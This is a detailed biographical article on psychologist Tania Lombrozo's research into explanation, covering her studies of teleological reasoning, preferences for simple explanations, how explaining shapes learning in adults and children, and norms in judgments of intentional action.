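# Tania Lombrozo: A Career in the Psychology of Explanation

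## Student years at Stanford and Harvard and the first experiments on explanation

Tania Lombrozo is an American cognitive psychologist who studies why people look for explanations, which ones they accept, and how explaining things changes what they believe. She earned two bachelor's degrees at Stanford University in 2002 and a doctorate in psychology at Harvard University in 2006. She taught at the University of California, Berkeley, from 2006 to 2018 and then moved to Princeton University, where she is a professor of psychology and directs the Concepts and Cognition Lab.

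In this line of research, an explanation is an answer to a "why" or "how" question, and one question can have several good answers. If someone asks why a kettle has a handle, "so that people can lift it without burning themselves" is a teleological, or functional, explanation, which cites a function or purpose. "Because a worker riveted it on at the factory" is a mechanistic explanation, which cites the parts and causal processes that produced the handle. These two answers are compatible, but some questions seem to have only a mechanistic answer. Most educated adults will say that rain falls because water vapor condenses, and will resist the suggestion that it falls so that plants can grow. Lombrozo's first experiments on explanation examined when adults accept teleological explanations, and why.

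### Stanford, two laboratories and Harvard

Lombrozo's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists her Stanford degrees as a B.S. in Symbolic Systems and a B.A. in Philosophy. Symbolic Systems is an undergraduate program on minds and computers that combines courses in computer science, linguistics, philosophy and psychology. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology and of mind, supervised her honors thesis, "Optimality and teleology in adaptationist explanations of cognition," which won a university medal. An adaptationist explanation accounts for a trait by the advantage that led natural selection to favor it. One such explanation for fear of heights is that it kept our ancestors away from cliffs. These explanations cite a purpose that nobody intended, and Lombrozo returned in her doctoral work to the puzzle of how such a purpose can explain anything.

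Lombrozo's early laboratory work was on language and vision rather than explanation. Her earlier *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) lists a 2000 paper with Marta Kutas's group on how the brain responds to nouns, verbs and words that can be either, and a 2005 paper with Donald MacLeod's group on how vision averages information across space.

Lombrozo's adviser at Harvard was Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist who had argued that children's everyday knowledge is structured like a theory, with principles of cause and explanation at its center. That view is incomplete without an account of what people count as an explanation. Lombrozo studied this question experimentally in her dissertation, "Understanding explanation: Studies in teleology, simplicity, and causal knowledge."

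### When a purpose counts as an explanation

Teleological explanations, which explain a thing by its purpose, appear to put the effect before its cause. A heart can pump blood only once it exists, so how could the pumping explain why the heart is there? In 1976 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a function F explains a thing X if X results in F and X is there *because* it results in F. On this view, citing a purpose is a short way of describing a causal history. Eyes, for example, produce sight, and they spread through animal populations because earlier eyes produced sight.

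Wright described when such explanations are legitimate. In *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, Lombrozo and Carey (2006) tested whether ordinary adults follow the same rule. Psychologists had mostly described adults as judging by subject matter, accepting explanations that cite a purpose for tools and body parts but not for rocks. But subject matter and causal history usually go together, since people design tools and natural selection shapes body parts. To separate the two, Lombrozo and Carey wrote short stories in which the same useful feature came about in different ways.

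In one set of stories, Sally owns a park where tourists picnic in caves, and the tourists like large caves for their echoes. In the design version, Sally knows this and enlarges her caves to produce more echoes. In the unwitting version, she notices that large caves are popular but doesn't know why, and enlarges the rest. In the accident version, she widens the caves by mistake while making them safer, and the tourists love the result. Other sets had matching stories about body parts and manufactured objects. Thirty-six Harvard undergraduates each read three stories and judged possible answers to a question such as why Sally's caves are large.

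The teleological answer was that larger caves produce echoes. Participants accepted such answers 86 percent of the time for design stories, 50 percent for unwitting ones, and 17 percent for accidents. Subject matter made no detectable difference, though with only 36 participants a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

The 50 percent figure is surprising because the echoes did cause the enlargement in the unwitting story. Without them there would have been no popularity and no digging, so by Wright's rule everyone should have accepted the teleological answer. Perhaps half the readers had missed the causal link, so Lombrozo and Carey gave unwitting stories to 32 more students and also asked whether the feature would have come about without its function. The students affirmed the link 81 percent of the time but accepted the teleological answer only 53 percent of the time, so many of them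 saw the link and still did not accept the answer.

Natural selection has no designer, so it offers a good test of whether people require one before accepting a teleological explanation. A further 36 students read about a lemur with large eyes that help it catch bugs in dim light, or about one of two similar animals. When natural selection had produced the feature, 94 percent accepted the teleological answer, compared with 78 percent when scientists had deliberately bred the animals for it. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction from what we would expect if people required an intention.

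Natural selection and deliberate design are familiar patterns that people can predict from, whereas Sally's blind response to popularity is not. So Lombrozo and Carey tried to make an unwitting process familiar. Fred, a genetic engineer, gives his weed-eating gophers pointy claws because customers prefer them, without knowing that the claws damage weed roots. Of the participants who judged a story of this kind on its own, 58 percent accepted the teleological answer, compared with 81 percent of those who first read two more stories in which Fred stumbled on useful features in the same way. Repeating accident stories produced no such rise, so mentioning functions repeatedly was not enough. However, acceptance of the mechanistic answer also rose, from 75 to 97 percent, so the repetition may have made readers more willing to accept any true cause. Lombrozo and Carey reply that the repeated stories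 marked all the relevant causes as regular.

Adults accept a purpose as an explanation when the function helped bring the thing about through a process that fits a predictable pattern. Lombrozo and Carey explained both requirements with a proposal they called Explanation for Export, which holds that explanations exist to supply information people can use to predict and intervene in new cases. People need to know causes to intervene, so the function must have played a causal role. To predict, they need causes that will matter again, so the process must fit a predictable pattern. For example, a forest fire needs both a spark and oxygen, but people blame the unattended campfire because campfires vary from one forest to the next and oxygen doesn't. The proposal goes well beyond the evidence, which came from small groups of students, mostly at Harvard, reading invented stories, but it gave Lombrozo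 a hypothesis about what explaining is for.

### Purpose as a default

Deborah Kelemen, a developmental psychologist, had found that young American and British children, unlike adults, accept purposes for nearly everything. They accept, for example, that clouds are for raining and that a rock is pointy so that animals won't sit on it. Kelemen called this promiscuous teleology and attributed it to how easily people think about one another's goals. Children stop showing this tendency with age and schooling, though they may not lose it.

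The Alzheimer's research addressed that last doubt. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Inside the Mind of a Creationist*, Lombrozo suspected that the childhood preference might be a lifelong default that knowledge of natural causes suppresses but does not remove. If so, it should return when dementia weakens that knowledge. Lombrozo and Deborah Zaitchik, of Massachusetts General Hospital, first reported the research at a conference in *Teleological Explanation in Alzheimer's Disease* (2006). Kelemen joined them for the full study, published in 2007. The patients systematically and broadly preferred teleological explanations, as young children do and healthy adults do not.

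Alzheimer's disease damages memory and attention as well as causal knowledge, so the patients alone can't settle the question, but studies of healthy people help. In *The Human Function Compunction*, Kelemen and Rosset (2009) had adults judge explanations quickly. Hurried participants accepted more unwarranted explanations based on purpose, but they did no worse on bad physical explanations such as "hills form because floodwater freezes," so haste had not made them careless in general. Kelemen and two colleagues later found the same tendency in physical scientists working under time pressure, according to Newswise's *Even Professional Scientists Are Compelled to See Purpose in Nature*.

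A default of this kind does not necessarily contradict Lombrozo and Carey's account. Someone who says that rain exists for plants may be ignoring causal history altogether, or may be assuming that rain came about because it benefits plants. Lombrozo and Carey had raised both possibilities for children. A child's or patient's preference for explanations that cite a purpose is consistent with either.

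### One disease or two

The second case from the thesis years concerns Occam's razor, the maxim that one should not assume more than one needs. Scientists and philosophers have long recommended it. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) measured how strongly people follow it in ordinary judgment, and what happens when the simple answer is probably wrong. She counted an explanation as simpler if it invoked fewer causes. She published the paper from Berkeley but had presented some of the results in 2004.

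Participants played the role of doctors on the planet Zorg, home to 750 aliens. One alien, Treda, had sore minttels and purple spots. One disease, D1, always caused both symptoms, while D2 caused one and D3 caused the other. When asked for the most satisfying explanation and given no further information, 96 percent of participants chose D1 alone.

That might be plain good sense. If all three diseases are about equally rare, having one is likelier than having two. So in the next experiment Lombrozo told 144 students how common each disease was, in eight versions with 18 students apiece. In one version D1 afflicts 50 aliens, D2 afflicts 268 and D3 afflicts 280. If D2 and D3 strike independently, the comparison is:

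- P(D1) = 50/750 ≈ 0.067
- P(D2) × P(D3) = 268/750 × 280/750 ≈ 0.133

Both explanations guarantee both symptoms, so the symptoms favor neither, and the two-disease answer is twice as probable. About 100 aliens should have D2 and D3 together, against 50 with D1. Two thirds of the students chose D1 anyway. Results from five of the eight versions show the pattern:

| Aliens with D1 | Aliens with D2 | Aliens with D3 | Expected with both D2 and D3 | Students choosing D1 |
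|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 3 | 94% |
| 50 | 195 | 214 | 56 | 89% |
| 50 | 250 | 220 | 73 | 61% |
| 50 | 268 | 280 | 100 | 67% |
| 50 | 610 | 620 | 504 | 39% |

The numbers are noisy, with only 18 people in each row, but the students clearly did not ignore the base rates. Lombrozo compared them with an ideal reasoner who picks each answer as often as it is likely to be true. As a group, they adjusted to the base rates about as steeply as that reasoner would, but they behaved as if, before seeing any figures, they already thought the single disease was about four times as likely as the pair (95 percent confidence interval 2.3 to 6). In the version worked above, combining those initial odds of 4 to 1 with base rates that favored the pair 2 to 1 gives odds of 2 to 1 for D1, which matches the two thirds she observed. The pair therefore had to be roughly four times as probable as the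 single disease for the group to split evenly.

In a follow-up, participants saw pictures of aliens testing positive or negative instead of written figures, and then estimated how common each disease was. Most estimates were accurate, but people who chose D1 when it was the less probable answer overestimated how common it was. About 7 percent of the aliens they saw had D1. When the pair was twice as likely, those who chose D1 estimated 19 percent on average, and those who chose the pair estimated 8 percent. When the pair was ten times as likely, the averages were 29 and 10 percent. The second difference was not significant on its own, but the effect was clear when the two versions were analyzed together. People seem to have adjusted their estimates to fit the explanation they had chosen.

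### Is the preference a mistake?

Judged by the stated base rates, two thirds of the students in the worked example chose the less probable answer. Weak arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason, because 69 percent of the students could compute a joint probability when asked, and that skill was barely related to their choices.

Participants readily gave up their preference for the simpler explanation, however. In the version where 73 aliens should have both D2 and D3, 61 percent had chosen D1, the simpler explanation. When Lombrozo told new participants that about 73 aliens had both, the share fell to 17 percent. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one lowered it only to 46 percent, which was not reliably different from 61. People seem to rely on simplicity when they have to guess a probability, and to stop once they are told it. This makes the preference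 easier to defend, since people are rarely told the probabilities. One defense, given by Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), is that if most diseases are rare, having one is generally more likely than having two, so simplicity is a usable cue to probability.

How useful the cue is also depends on what people count. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo (2017) distinguished the total number of causes in an explanation from the number left unexplained. Suppose Billy is tired and losing weight because of insomnia and a poor appetite. Adding that depression caused both raises the total from two causes to three but cuts the unexplained ones from two to one. In a version of this case about aliens, 83 percent of participants preferred the fuller explanation with the single root cause. In a comparison case, the extra cause explained only one disease, so the number of unexplained causes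 stayed the same, and 44 percent chose the fuller explanation, close to an even split. Participants were judging the explanations by the number of unexplained causes.

Counting unexplained causes is more sensible, because each one is a separate assumption that multiplies the explanation's probability by another number below one. But when Pacer and Lombrozo showed participants how often the diseases actually occurred together, participants still favored the single root, as if they had given it a starting probability of 69 percent. The researchers also found that committing to a simpler but less likely explanation distorted people's memory of what they had seen, in line with the 2007 result. The studies were online, and about half the recruits in the first two were excluded for failing the reading checks, so the figures describe attentive readers.

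Thomas Blanchard, Lombrozo and Shaun Nichols offered a different defense in *Bayesian Occam's Razor Is a Razor of the People* (2018). The idea comes from statistics: a flexible hypothesis can fit almost any data, so it deserves less credit for fitting the data that turn up. Take a coin that lands heads six times in ten. If the coin is fair, the exact sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The rival hypothesis is that the coin has some unknown bias, with every value equally likely. Tuned after the fact to 60 percent heads, it does better, at about 1 in 837. But nobody knew the bias beforehand, and averaging over all the values it might have had gives

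∫₀¹ p⁶(1 − p)⁴ dp = 1/2310,

which is worse than the fair coin. Ordinary probability theory penalizes the flexible hypothesis without any added rule in favor of simplicity. Blanchard, Lombrozo and Nichols found that people's judgments follow this logic, marking down flexible hypotheses even where a tuned version would fit better. It is a good defense of a taste for simplicity in general. It can't rescue the doctors of Zorg, though, because there both explanations predict the symptoms with certainty and neither is more flexible than the other.

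People also do not always prefer the simple explanation. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults compared a simple explanation with a complex one. The preference for simplicity was strongest in the Zorg arrangement, where one cause or two account for two independent effects. It was modest when two causes had to act together to produce a single effect, and it reversed under a third causal structure, so the factor of four applies to only one kind of problem.

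In recent statements, Lombrozo keeps the core of the 2007 result and adopts the later way of counting. In an interview from the podcast *Choiceology*, published in October 2026 as *What makes an explanation ring true even when it's not?* (Milkman, 2026), she said that "figuring out what counts as simple isn't really simple at all." She suggested that a simple causal explanation might be one with fewer causes "that you just have to assume hold true." She added that most of the research suggests people still lean toward such explanations when they have evidence about what is probable.

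## Berkeley: how explaining changes what people learn

Lombrozo joined the psychology department at Berkeley as an assistant professor in 2006. She became an associate professor in 2013 and a full professor, with the Class of 1944 Chair, in 2017. She was also an affiliate of the philosophy department throughout her time at Berkeley. She founded the Concepts and Cognition Lab at the university, and it was running by 2010. She also taught courses with the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, with the computational cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths, and with the philosopher John Campbell and the physicist Saul Perlmutter.

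At Berkeley, Lombrozo turned from the explanations people accept, the subject of her thesis, to what explaining does to the person who explains. She and Carey had proposed that explanations exist to supply information for new cases. If so, people who explain what they are studying should learn things they can apply to new cases. Educational psychologists had already found something like this, known as the self-explanation effect. Students who explain a physics solution or a biology text to themselves learn more than students who think aloud or read the material twice, and the advantage is largest on problems that go beyond what they studied. The effect is puzzling because the students who explain get no information that the others lack.

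Lombrozo did most of this work with others. Joseph Jay Williams, a graduate student at Berkeley, ran the main experiments on adults with her. Bob Rehder, of New York University, joined them for some of these, and he and Lombrozo also studied how functions affect the way people classify living things. Gopnik led a research initiative on causal learning that paid for Lombrozo and Cristine Legare, of the University of Texas at Austin, to extend the work to children. Caren Walker, another Berkeley graduate student, studied preschoolers with Gopnik, Lombrozo and Legare. Lombrozo and Elizabeth Bonawitz tested whether children weigh simplicity against probability, as the adults playing doctor on Zorg had done. The two later studied with Walker whether explaining makes children favor simpler hypotheses.

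### Glorps and drents

Some philosophers hold that to explain something is to show that it is an instance of a general pattern. If we say that Bob has a cold because he caught a germ from someone, we treat his cold as one case of a pattern that covers many other illnesses. On this view, an explanation is better when its pattern covers more cases. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo (2010) therefore predicted that people who are trying to explain something should find broad patterns that other people miss.

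To test it, they invented two kinds of alien robot, glorps and drents, and drew four of each. Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so body shape sorted six of the eight robots correctly. Feet sorted all eight, because every glorp had pointy feet and every drent had flat ones, but this was harder to see because each robot's feet had a different shape. Each robot also had two colors, unrelated to its kind.

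In the first experiment, 150 people saw the robots one at a time for 50 seconds each, with the correct label. Half were asked to explain why each robot might be a glorp or a drent, and the other half were asked to describe it. Everyone then sorted new robots and said how they thought glorps and drents differed. The second experiment, with 240 people, compared explaining with thinking aloud. The third, with 120 students online, showed all eight robots together for two minutes and compared explaining with studying in any way they liked.

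| Experiment | Group | People | Reported the foot rule | Reported the body rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain | 75 | 26 (35%) | 14 (19%) |
| 1 | Describe | 75 | 6 (8%) | 40 (53%) |
| 2 | Explain | 120 | 48 (40%) | 29 (24%) |
| 2 | Think aloud | 120 | 16 (13%) | 39 (33%) |
| 3 | Explain | 60 | 17 (28%) | 9 (15%) |
| 3 | Free study | 60 | 8 (13%) | 19 (32%) |

Over the three experiments, 36 percent of the explainers found the foot rule, compared with 12 percent of everyone else. In the first experiment, 40 of the 75 explainers and 46 of the 75 describers reported one rule or the other, so the prompt affected which rule people found but didn't make explainers better at finding one. Explainers also did better on new robots whose feet had shapes they had never seen, so they had learned something about pointiness and flatness and had not just memorized eight pairs of feet.

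Williams and Lombrozo concluded that explaining constrains learning. Someone who has to say why a robot is a glorp needs a pattern that the robot fits, and a pattern with no exceptions is a better answer than one with two. People who only describe or study the robots don't need such a pattern and can stop at body shape.

### Attention, gaps and hints

The explainers' advantage can't come from extra time, because both groups in each experiment had the same amount. Greater attention doesn't explain it well either. The describers mentioned the robots' feet more often than the explainers did and were better at recognizing most of the original robots afterward, but they still missed the rule about the feet. They tended to name specific shapes, such as triangles, while explainers more often used words like "pointy" that cover several shapes. Explainers also used broader words for color, even though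 there was no color pattern to find.

Many educational psychologists favor another account, that explaining helps by exposing gaps in what people know. Someone who tries to explain why a square-bodied robot is a drent will notice that the body rule has failed. In the second experiment, each participant explained or thought aloud about only two robots, and for half of them these were the two that broke the body rule. Because of an error, there are records of who noticed the exceptions for only 103 people. Among those, about 65 percent of the people who thought aloud knew that some robots broke the rule. Only 13 percent of the think-aloud group found the foot rule, so noticing the gap was evidently not enough to make people fill it. Explaining the exceptions may have worked better than explaining ordinary robots, but the difference was reliable on only some measures.

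The prompt could also have worked as a hint that there was a rule to find. Williams and Lombrozo guarded against this in the last two experiments by telling everyone that they would have to sort new robots later. In the third experiment, they also asked participants how likely they thought it was that a single feature separated all the glorps from all the drents. The explainers' average answer was 38 percent and the other group's was 42 percent, so the prompt did not make people more confident that such a feature existed.

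A subtler version of this objection remains. People could easily hear "Explain why this might be a glorp" as "say what makes something a glorp." Williams and Lombrozo reply that this is not an alternative to their account, since looking for a definition is one way of looking for a general pattern. That seems fair, but to learn whether other "why" questions have the same effect, we need experiments that ask about something besides category membership.

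Explainers might reach the broader rule because they are more likely to think of it, or because they are better at recognizing that it is right. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* (2020) separated these two steps in a new category-learning task and found that explaining helps people think of the rule. Williams and Lombrozo (2013) argued that explainers looking for a broad pattern draw on prior knowledge as well as the cases in front of them.

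### When the pattern has exceptions

If explaining makes people look for broad patterns, it should impair learning when those patterns are unreliable. An account based on attention or effort does not predict this. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, tested the prediction with ten vehicles of two kinds, called Dax and Kez. Each vehicle had a unique color, a feature suited to a hot or cold climate, such as "drives on glaciers" or "drives in jungles," and three irrelevant features. In the reliable version, every Dax suited the cold and every Kez suited the heat. In the misleading version, two of the ten vehicles had the wrong climate feature. Participants could get a perfect score in either version by memorizing the ten colors.

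The 240 participants sorted the vehicles repeatedly, seeing the correct answer after each one, until they got all ten right or had gone through the set 15 times. Half explained each answer and half thought aloud. In the reliable version, the explainers were slightly faster, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In the misleading version, they were slower, and 52 percent of them never reached a perfect score, compared with 25 percent of those who thought aloud. In both versions, the explainers knew more about the climate features and less about the colors on later tests.

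This result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that explaining helps mainly by exposing gaps. Both groups saw the climate rule fail twice in every round. If explaining made people more sensitive to such failures, the explainers should have been the first to give up the climate rule and learn the colors.

In the second experiment, 164 participants learned whether each of ten people often or rarely gave to charity. Each person had a name and a photograph, and age and personality also predicted giving, either perfectly or with two exceptions each. One group explained each person's behavior while studying. The other group expected to explain it later, so both groups had reason to think that explanations existed. Explaining did not affect the number of errors when the patterns were perfect. When there were exceptions, the explainers made more errors, most clearly on the people who broke the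 patterns, and the difference was still there in the fifth and last round.

The prompt did not point people toward patterns. The question of why Laura rarely donates concerns one person, and could just as well have directed attention to her name and face. Williams and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the same tendency may feed stereotypes, superstitions and conspiracy theories when people explain a single unusual case or a chance event. They also point out that ignoring exceptions can be the better policy, since real patterns in noisy data often have exceptions.

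### Gears, blocks and preschoolers

The studies of children used questions about how things work and why things happen, so they help address the worry about the word "glorp." In *Selective effects of explanation on learning during early childhood*, Legare and Lombrozo (2014) showed 95 children aged three to five a toy with five interlocking gears, in which a crank turned a fan. Some gears had decorative parts that did nothing. For the next 40 seconds, half the children answered the question "Can you tell me how this works?" and the other half just looked at the toy. The experimenter then secretly removed a gear and gave the children several tasks.

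| Task | Asked to explain | Only looked |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a part that would make the toy work | 50% | 23% |
| Rebuild the toy so that it works | 54% | 26% |
| Pick the part with the missing gear's color | 25% | 34% |
| Put the decorative parts back on the right gears | 21% | 55% |

The explainers learned more about how the toy worked and less about how it looked. The color scores differ little, and guessing among the five parts would give 20 percent, so most of the evidence that explaining reduced learning about the toy's appearance comes from the decorative parts. The reduction appeared in three- and four-year-olds but not in five-year-olds.

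Asking how a toy works directs a child's attention to its workings, so in a second study Legare and Lombrozo used vaguer requests. They asked 87 children aged three to six either to explain the machine or to describe it. The children seem to have heard these as the same request, since 17 of 41 gave an explanation in one group and 21 of 46 in the other. The researchers therefore compared the 38 children who had explained with the 49 who had said something else. Of those who explained, 84 percent could later build a new machine that worked, compared with 55 percent of the rest. Explainers and non-explainers remembered the toy's appearance about equally well. The comparison shows only a correlation. Older children explained more often, and although the difference held up when the researchers took age into account, children who understood the gears from the start would have found them easier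 to explain.

In *Explaining prompts children to privilege inductively rich properties*, Walker, Lombrozo and colleagues (2014) tested whether children infer what is inside an object from how it looks or from what it does. Children aged three to five watched an experimenter put three blocks on a box. Two of the blocks looked identical, but only one of them made the box play music. The third looked different but also made the box play music. After each block, the experimenter asked half the children why the box had or hadn't played music, and the other half only whether it had. She then opened a door in the first musical block to reveal a red pin and asked which of the other two blocks also had something inside.

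Over four rounds, the 54 children who had to explain chose the other musical block an average of 2.98 times, compared with 1.61 times for the 54 who did not. Without having to explain, three- and four-year-olds mostly chose by appearance. The children might have taken the red pin as the experimenter's own answer to her "why" question, so in a further experiment one adult asked the question and another, who had not seen the demonstration, opened the door. The result was the same. In another experiment, with 108 new children, the experimenter called the block a "blicket" and asked for the other blicket. The explainers again chose the other musical block more often, 1.91 times out of 4 compared with 0.72 for the rest, though they were about evenly divided between the two choices.

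In the blicket experiment, children benefited from being asked "why" even when they did not give a good explanation. Eleven children mostly answered with something like "I don't know," but they still chose the musical block 48 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for children who were never asked. In the gear studies, however, the children who gave an explanation did best. Perhaps a "why" question is enough to make a child look for a cause, but the child has to find it to work out how a set of gears fits together.

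Walker and colleagues also ran a memory test to check whether explaining just made children more alert. Thirty-six four-year-olds learned whether each of four blocks played music, what was inside it, what it was called and which sticker it had. The insides and names went with the music, but the stickers did not. Children who explained remembered the music and the names better and the stickers worse, with no reliable difference for the insides. A general boost to attention should have improved memory for the stickers too. The test doesn't rule out that "why" questions direct attention specifically to causes, and the causes in these studies were also the features most useful for predicting other things. Walker and colleagues think that explaining fundamentally draws children to broad patterns, and that children favor causes because causes usually support such patterns. The robot results are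 better evidence for that claim, since a robot's feet don't obviously cause it to be a glorp.

### Why being selective might help

In 2023 Lombrozo and Emily Liquin, a psychologist then at New York University, built on results like these to propose a general hypothesis they called "picky with a purpose." It holds that explaining helps people learn because they are choosy about both what they want explained and which answers they accept. For example, they may wonder why a pie crust is soggy but not why the clock says 1:37, and they will accept an answer about the baking but not one about the Big Bang, even though the crust would not exist without both.

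If the hypothesis is right, people should be most satisfied by explanations that teach them something useful. They do report more satisfaction when they think they have learned more. In one experiment, participants took a bogus test that supposedly identified the explanations they would learn the most from, and the researchers then labeled explanations "high" or "low" at random. Participants believed they had learned more from the "high" ones and found them more satisfying. But actual learning, measured with multiple-choice questions or a recall task, was only weakly and inconsistently related to satisfaction.

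This is awkward for the hypothesis, because a taste for satisfying explanations is a poor guide if satisfaction is only weakly related to what a person has learned. Lombrozo and Liquin answer that the benefit may come from the search. People who want a satisfying explanation look for simple, broad patterns, and they may find a real one even if they are bad at judging afterward how much they learned. The robot experiments support this answer, but in those experiments Williams and Lombrozo had planted a pattern with no exceptions. When two of ten vehicles were exceptions to the pattern, the same kind of search kept half the explainers from finishing the task.

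## Between psychology and philosophy: joint work, awards and public writing

Lombrozo encountered philosophy and cognitive science in high school. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *2012 Janet Taylor Spence Award*, she recalled finding Steven Pinker's *The Language Instinct* and then reading every book she could find with "cognitive" in the title. In her last year of high school, she took a course with the philosopher Paul Churchland at the University of California, San Diego, near where she grew up. Pinker later sat on her dissertation committee, as did Godfrey-Smith, who had supervised her thesis at Stanford.

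In the same interview she called herself "too 'psychological' for a philosopher and too 'philosophical' for a psychologist." She added that she could draw on the ideas and methods of both fields, and felt at home in a small but growing community of researchers who did the same. Some of them work in experimental philosophy, which uses psychological experiments to test philosophical claims about ordinary concepts and intuitions. Lombrozo joined one of its liveliest debates, over what people mean when they say someone did something intentionally.

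### The chairman and the environment

The debate began with a story that the philosopher Joshua Knobe published in 2003. The vice-president of a company proposes a program that will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and it harms the environment. Knobe asked people whether the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, and 82 percent said yes. In a second version, the program helps the environment and the chairman is just as indifferent, but only 23 percent said he had helped it intentionally. Researchers call this difference the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect, and have since found it in other cultures and in preschool children.

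The result is puzzling because we normally decide whether someone meant to do a thing before we decide how much to blame them for it. It also conflicts with an account of intentional action that Knobe had helped to develop, which holds that a person who does something intentionally must want the outcome and intend to bring it about. The chairman expresses no such wish in either version.

Knobe concluded that moral considerations are part of the ordinary concept of intentional action. If so, our ability to understand other minds, which psychologists call theory of mind, serves to evaluate people as well as predict and explain what they do. Other researchers thought that the desire to blame the chairman or an emotional reaction to him distorts people's judgment. Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, argued that people are reasoning sensibly about evidence.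 Kevin Uttich was a member of Lombrozo's lab at Berkeley.

They argue that breaking a norm is better evidence about someone's mind than following one. A norm gives everyone a reason to comply, so a person who breaks it must have a stronger reason not to. If a speaker at a graduation ceremony wears a gown, we learn nothing about the speaker's tastes, because the occasion requires it. If someone wears the same gown in a café, we look for an explanation in that person's mind, such as a wish to look scholarly.

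The same reasoning applies to the chairman. If he accepts harm to the environment, we learn that he values profit more, but if he accepts a benefit, we learn little about how he ranks the two because he gives nothing up. Uttich and Lombrozo suggest that people may treat a low enough ranking of the environment as the desire or intention that an intentional act requires.

### Changing the norm and keeping the harm

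If Uttich and Lombrozo are right, people should respond to whether the chairman broke a norm, even when the outcome is the same. To test this, they gave each of 300 Berkeley undergraduates one of 12 stories. In one pair of stories, the chairman's program has a 25 percent chance of harming the environment, and the harm occurs. The industry standard allows risks below 45 percent in one version and below 5 percent in the other, so the chairman meets the standard in the first and breaks it in the second. Another pair involves a norm with no moral weight. The program will turn the company's "Gizmos" black, and the convention is to make them darker than blue in one version and lighter than blue in the other.

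The students rated, from 1 to 7, how appropriate it was to say that the person had brought about the side effect intentionally. They gave higher ratings when the person had broken a norm, with no reliable difference between moral norms and conventions.

But the effect was small. For the environmental program, the difference was unreliable until Uttich and Lombrozo repeated the test with 431 people. Ratings then averaged 4.96 when the chairman broke the standard and 4.42 when he met it. When they gave other participants Knobe's original stories with the same scale, the averages were 5.3 for harm and 1.4 for help. Changing harm to help therefore moved the ratings by almost four points, compared with about half a point for changing the norm. Uttich and Lombrozo reply that readers apply the ordinary norm against environmental harm to both versions, so ratings stay high even when the chairman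 meets the industry standard. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much of Knobe's effect comes from norms.

The stated standard might also have taught the students how much risk is bad. So in a second experiment, Uttich and Lombrozo used outcomes that people already have firm opinions about. They asked 96 students to imagine being assistant to a superhero or a supervillain and to evaluate someone for promotion. In one story, Bob the henchman robs a bank by releasing a neurotoxin. Traces of it will change how the townspeople react to a poison in their water, making them either sicker or healthier, and Bob doesn't care which. In the superhero version, the neurotoxin stops a robbery. A henchman's job is to do as much evil as possible, so Bob breaks a norm if he makes the town healthier.

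In the superhero stories, students rated harm as more intentional than help, just as Knobe's participants had. In the supervillain stories this difference disappeared, and the average rating was, if anything, higher for help. When the students answered from their own point of view, they still judged the harmful effects bad and the helpful ones good. If those opinions had determined what they called intentional, they should have rated harm as more intentional in both settings.

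Knobe's defenders could answer that the students rated Bob's intentions while speaking as the villain's assistant, so they may have been making moral judgments from the villain's side. Their ratings of intention did vary with how bad the side effect seemed from that perspective. Having people judge the henchman's intentions in their own voice would be a cleaner test. The experiment also had only eight students for each story.

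If breaking a norm reveals more about a person's mind than following one, it should also do more to change what people expect from that person. The third experiment tested this by asking a further 156 students to predict how the chairman, and a doctor in a similar story, would behave in the following month. Students who had read about a harmful side effect expected worse behavior than those who had read about a helpful one, though the difference was clear only for the chairman. However, students who had read about a helpful side effect also expected worse behavior than students who knew nothing about the person's past. This is awkward, since following a norm is supposed to reveal little. Uttich and Lombrozo suggest that being indifferent to a benefit itself breaks a norm, but they offered that explanation after seeing the result.

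Their account does better with some cases other researchers had devised. In one, a company president raises total sales but lowers sales in one division. Most people say he lowered the division's sales intentionally, though they think this neither bad nor blameworthy. In another, a city planner cleans up pollution and feels awful that the plan will put people out of work. People call the job losses bad but not intentional. On Uttich and Lombrozo's account, the president acted against a standing reason to raise sales everywhere, which reveals his priorities. The planner has said how he feels, so people don't need to infer it.

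Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) describe a rival explanation of why norms matter, from the philosopher Richard Holton. On his account, knowingly breaking a norm is enough for breaking it intentionally, while following a norm intentionally requires caring about it. This applies to any norm about what people ought to do, so it fits the result about the color of Gizmos equally well. Christopher Papadopoulos tested Uttich and Lombrozo's account more directly in a University of New South Wales dissertation, *Testing the rational scientist model of the side-effect effect*. Papadopoulos used psychiatric diagnoses to change which norms readers applied to a person, and the results of the first studies went against the account's prediction. The case that norms affect judgments of intention is therefore stronger than the case for Uttich and Lombrozo's explanation of why they do.

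*Science* featured the study as an Editor's Choice in psychology, and a poster on the work won a prize from the Society for Philosophy and Psychology. Lombrozo later used the side-effect effect to study explanation. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2018), in *Explanation classification depends on understanding*, found evidence that people are more likely to call what someone says an explanation if it produces understanding in the listener. They used the effect as a sign that people were making judgments about mental states.

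### Editor and society president

Knobe commented on a draft of the paper that disputed his interpretation, and he and Lombrozo became regular collaborators. In 2010 they and the philosopher Edouard Machery edited two special issues of the *Review of Philosophy and Psychology* on psychology and experimental philosophy. Lombrozo and Knobe then edited the first four volumes of *Oxford Studies in Experimental Philosophy* (2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021) with Shaun Nichols, her co-author on the simplicity research. She also taught research methods at summer institutes on experimental philosophy in 2009 and 2012.

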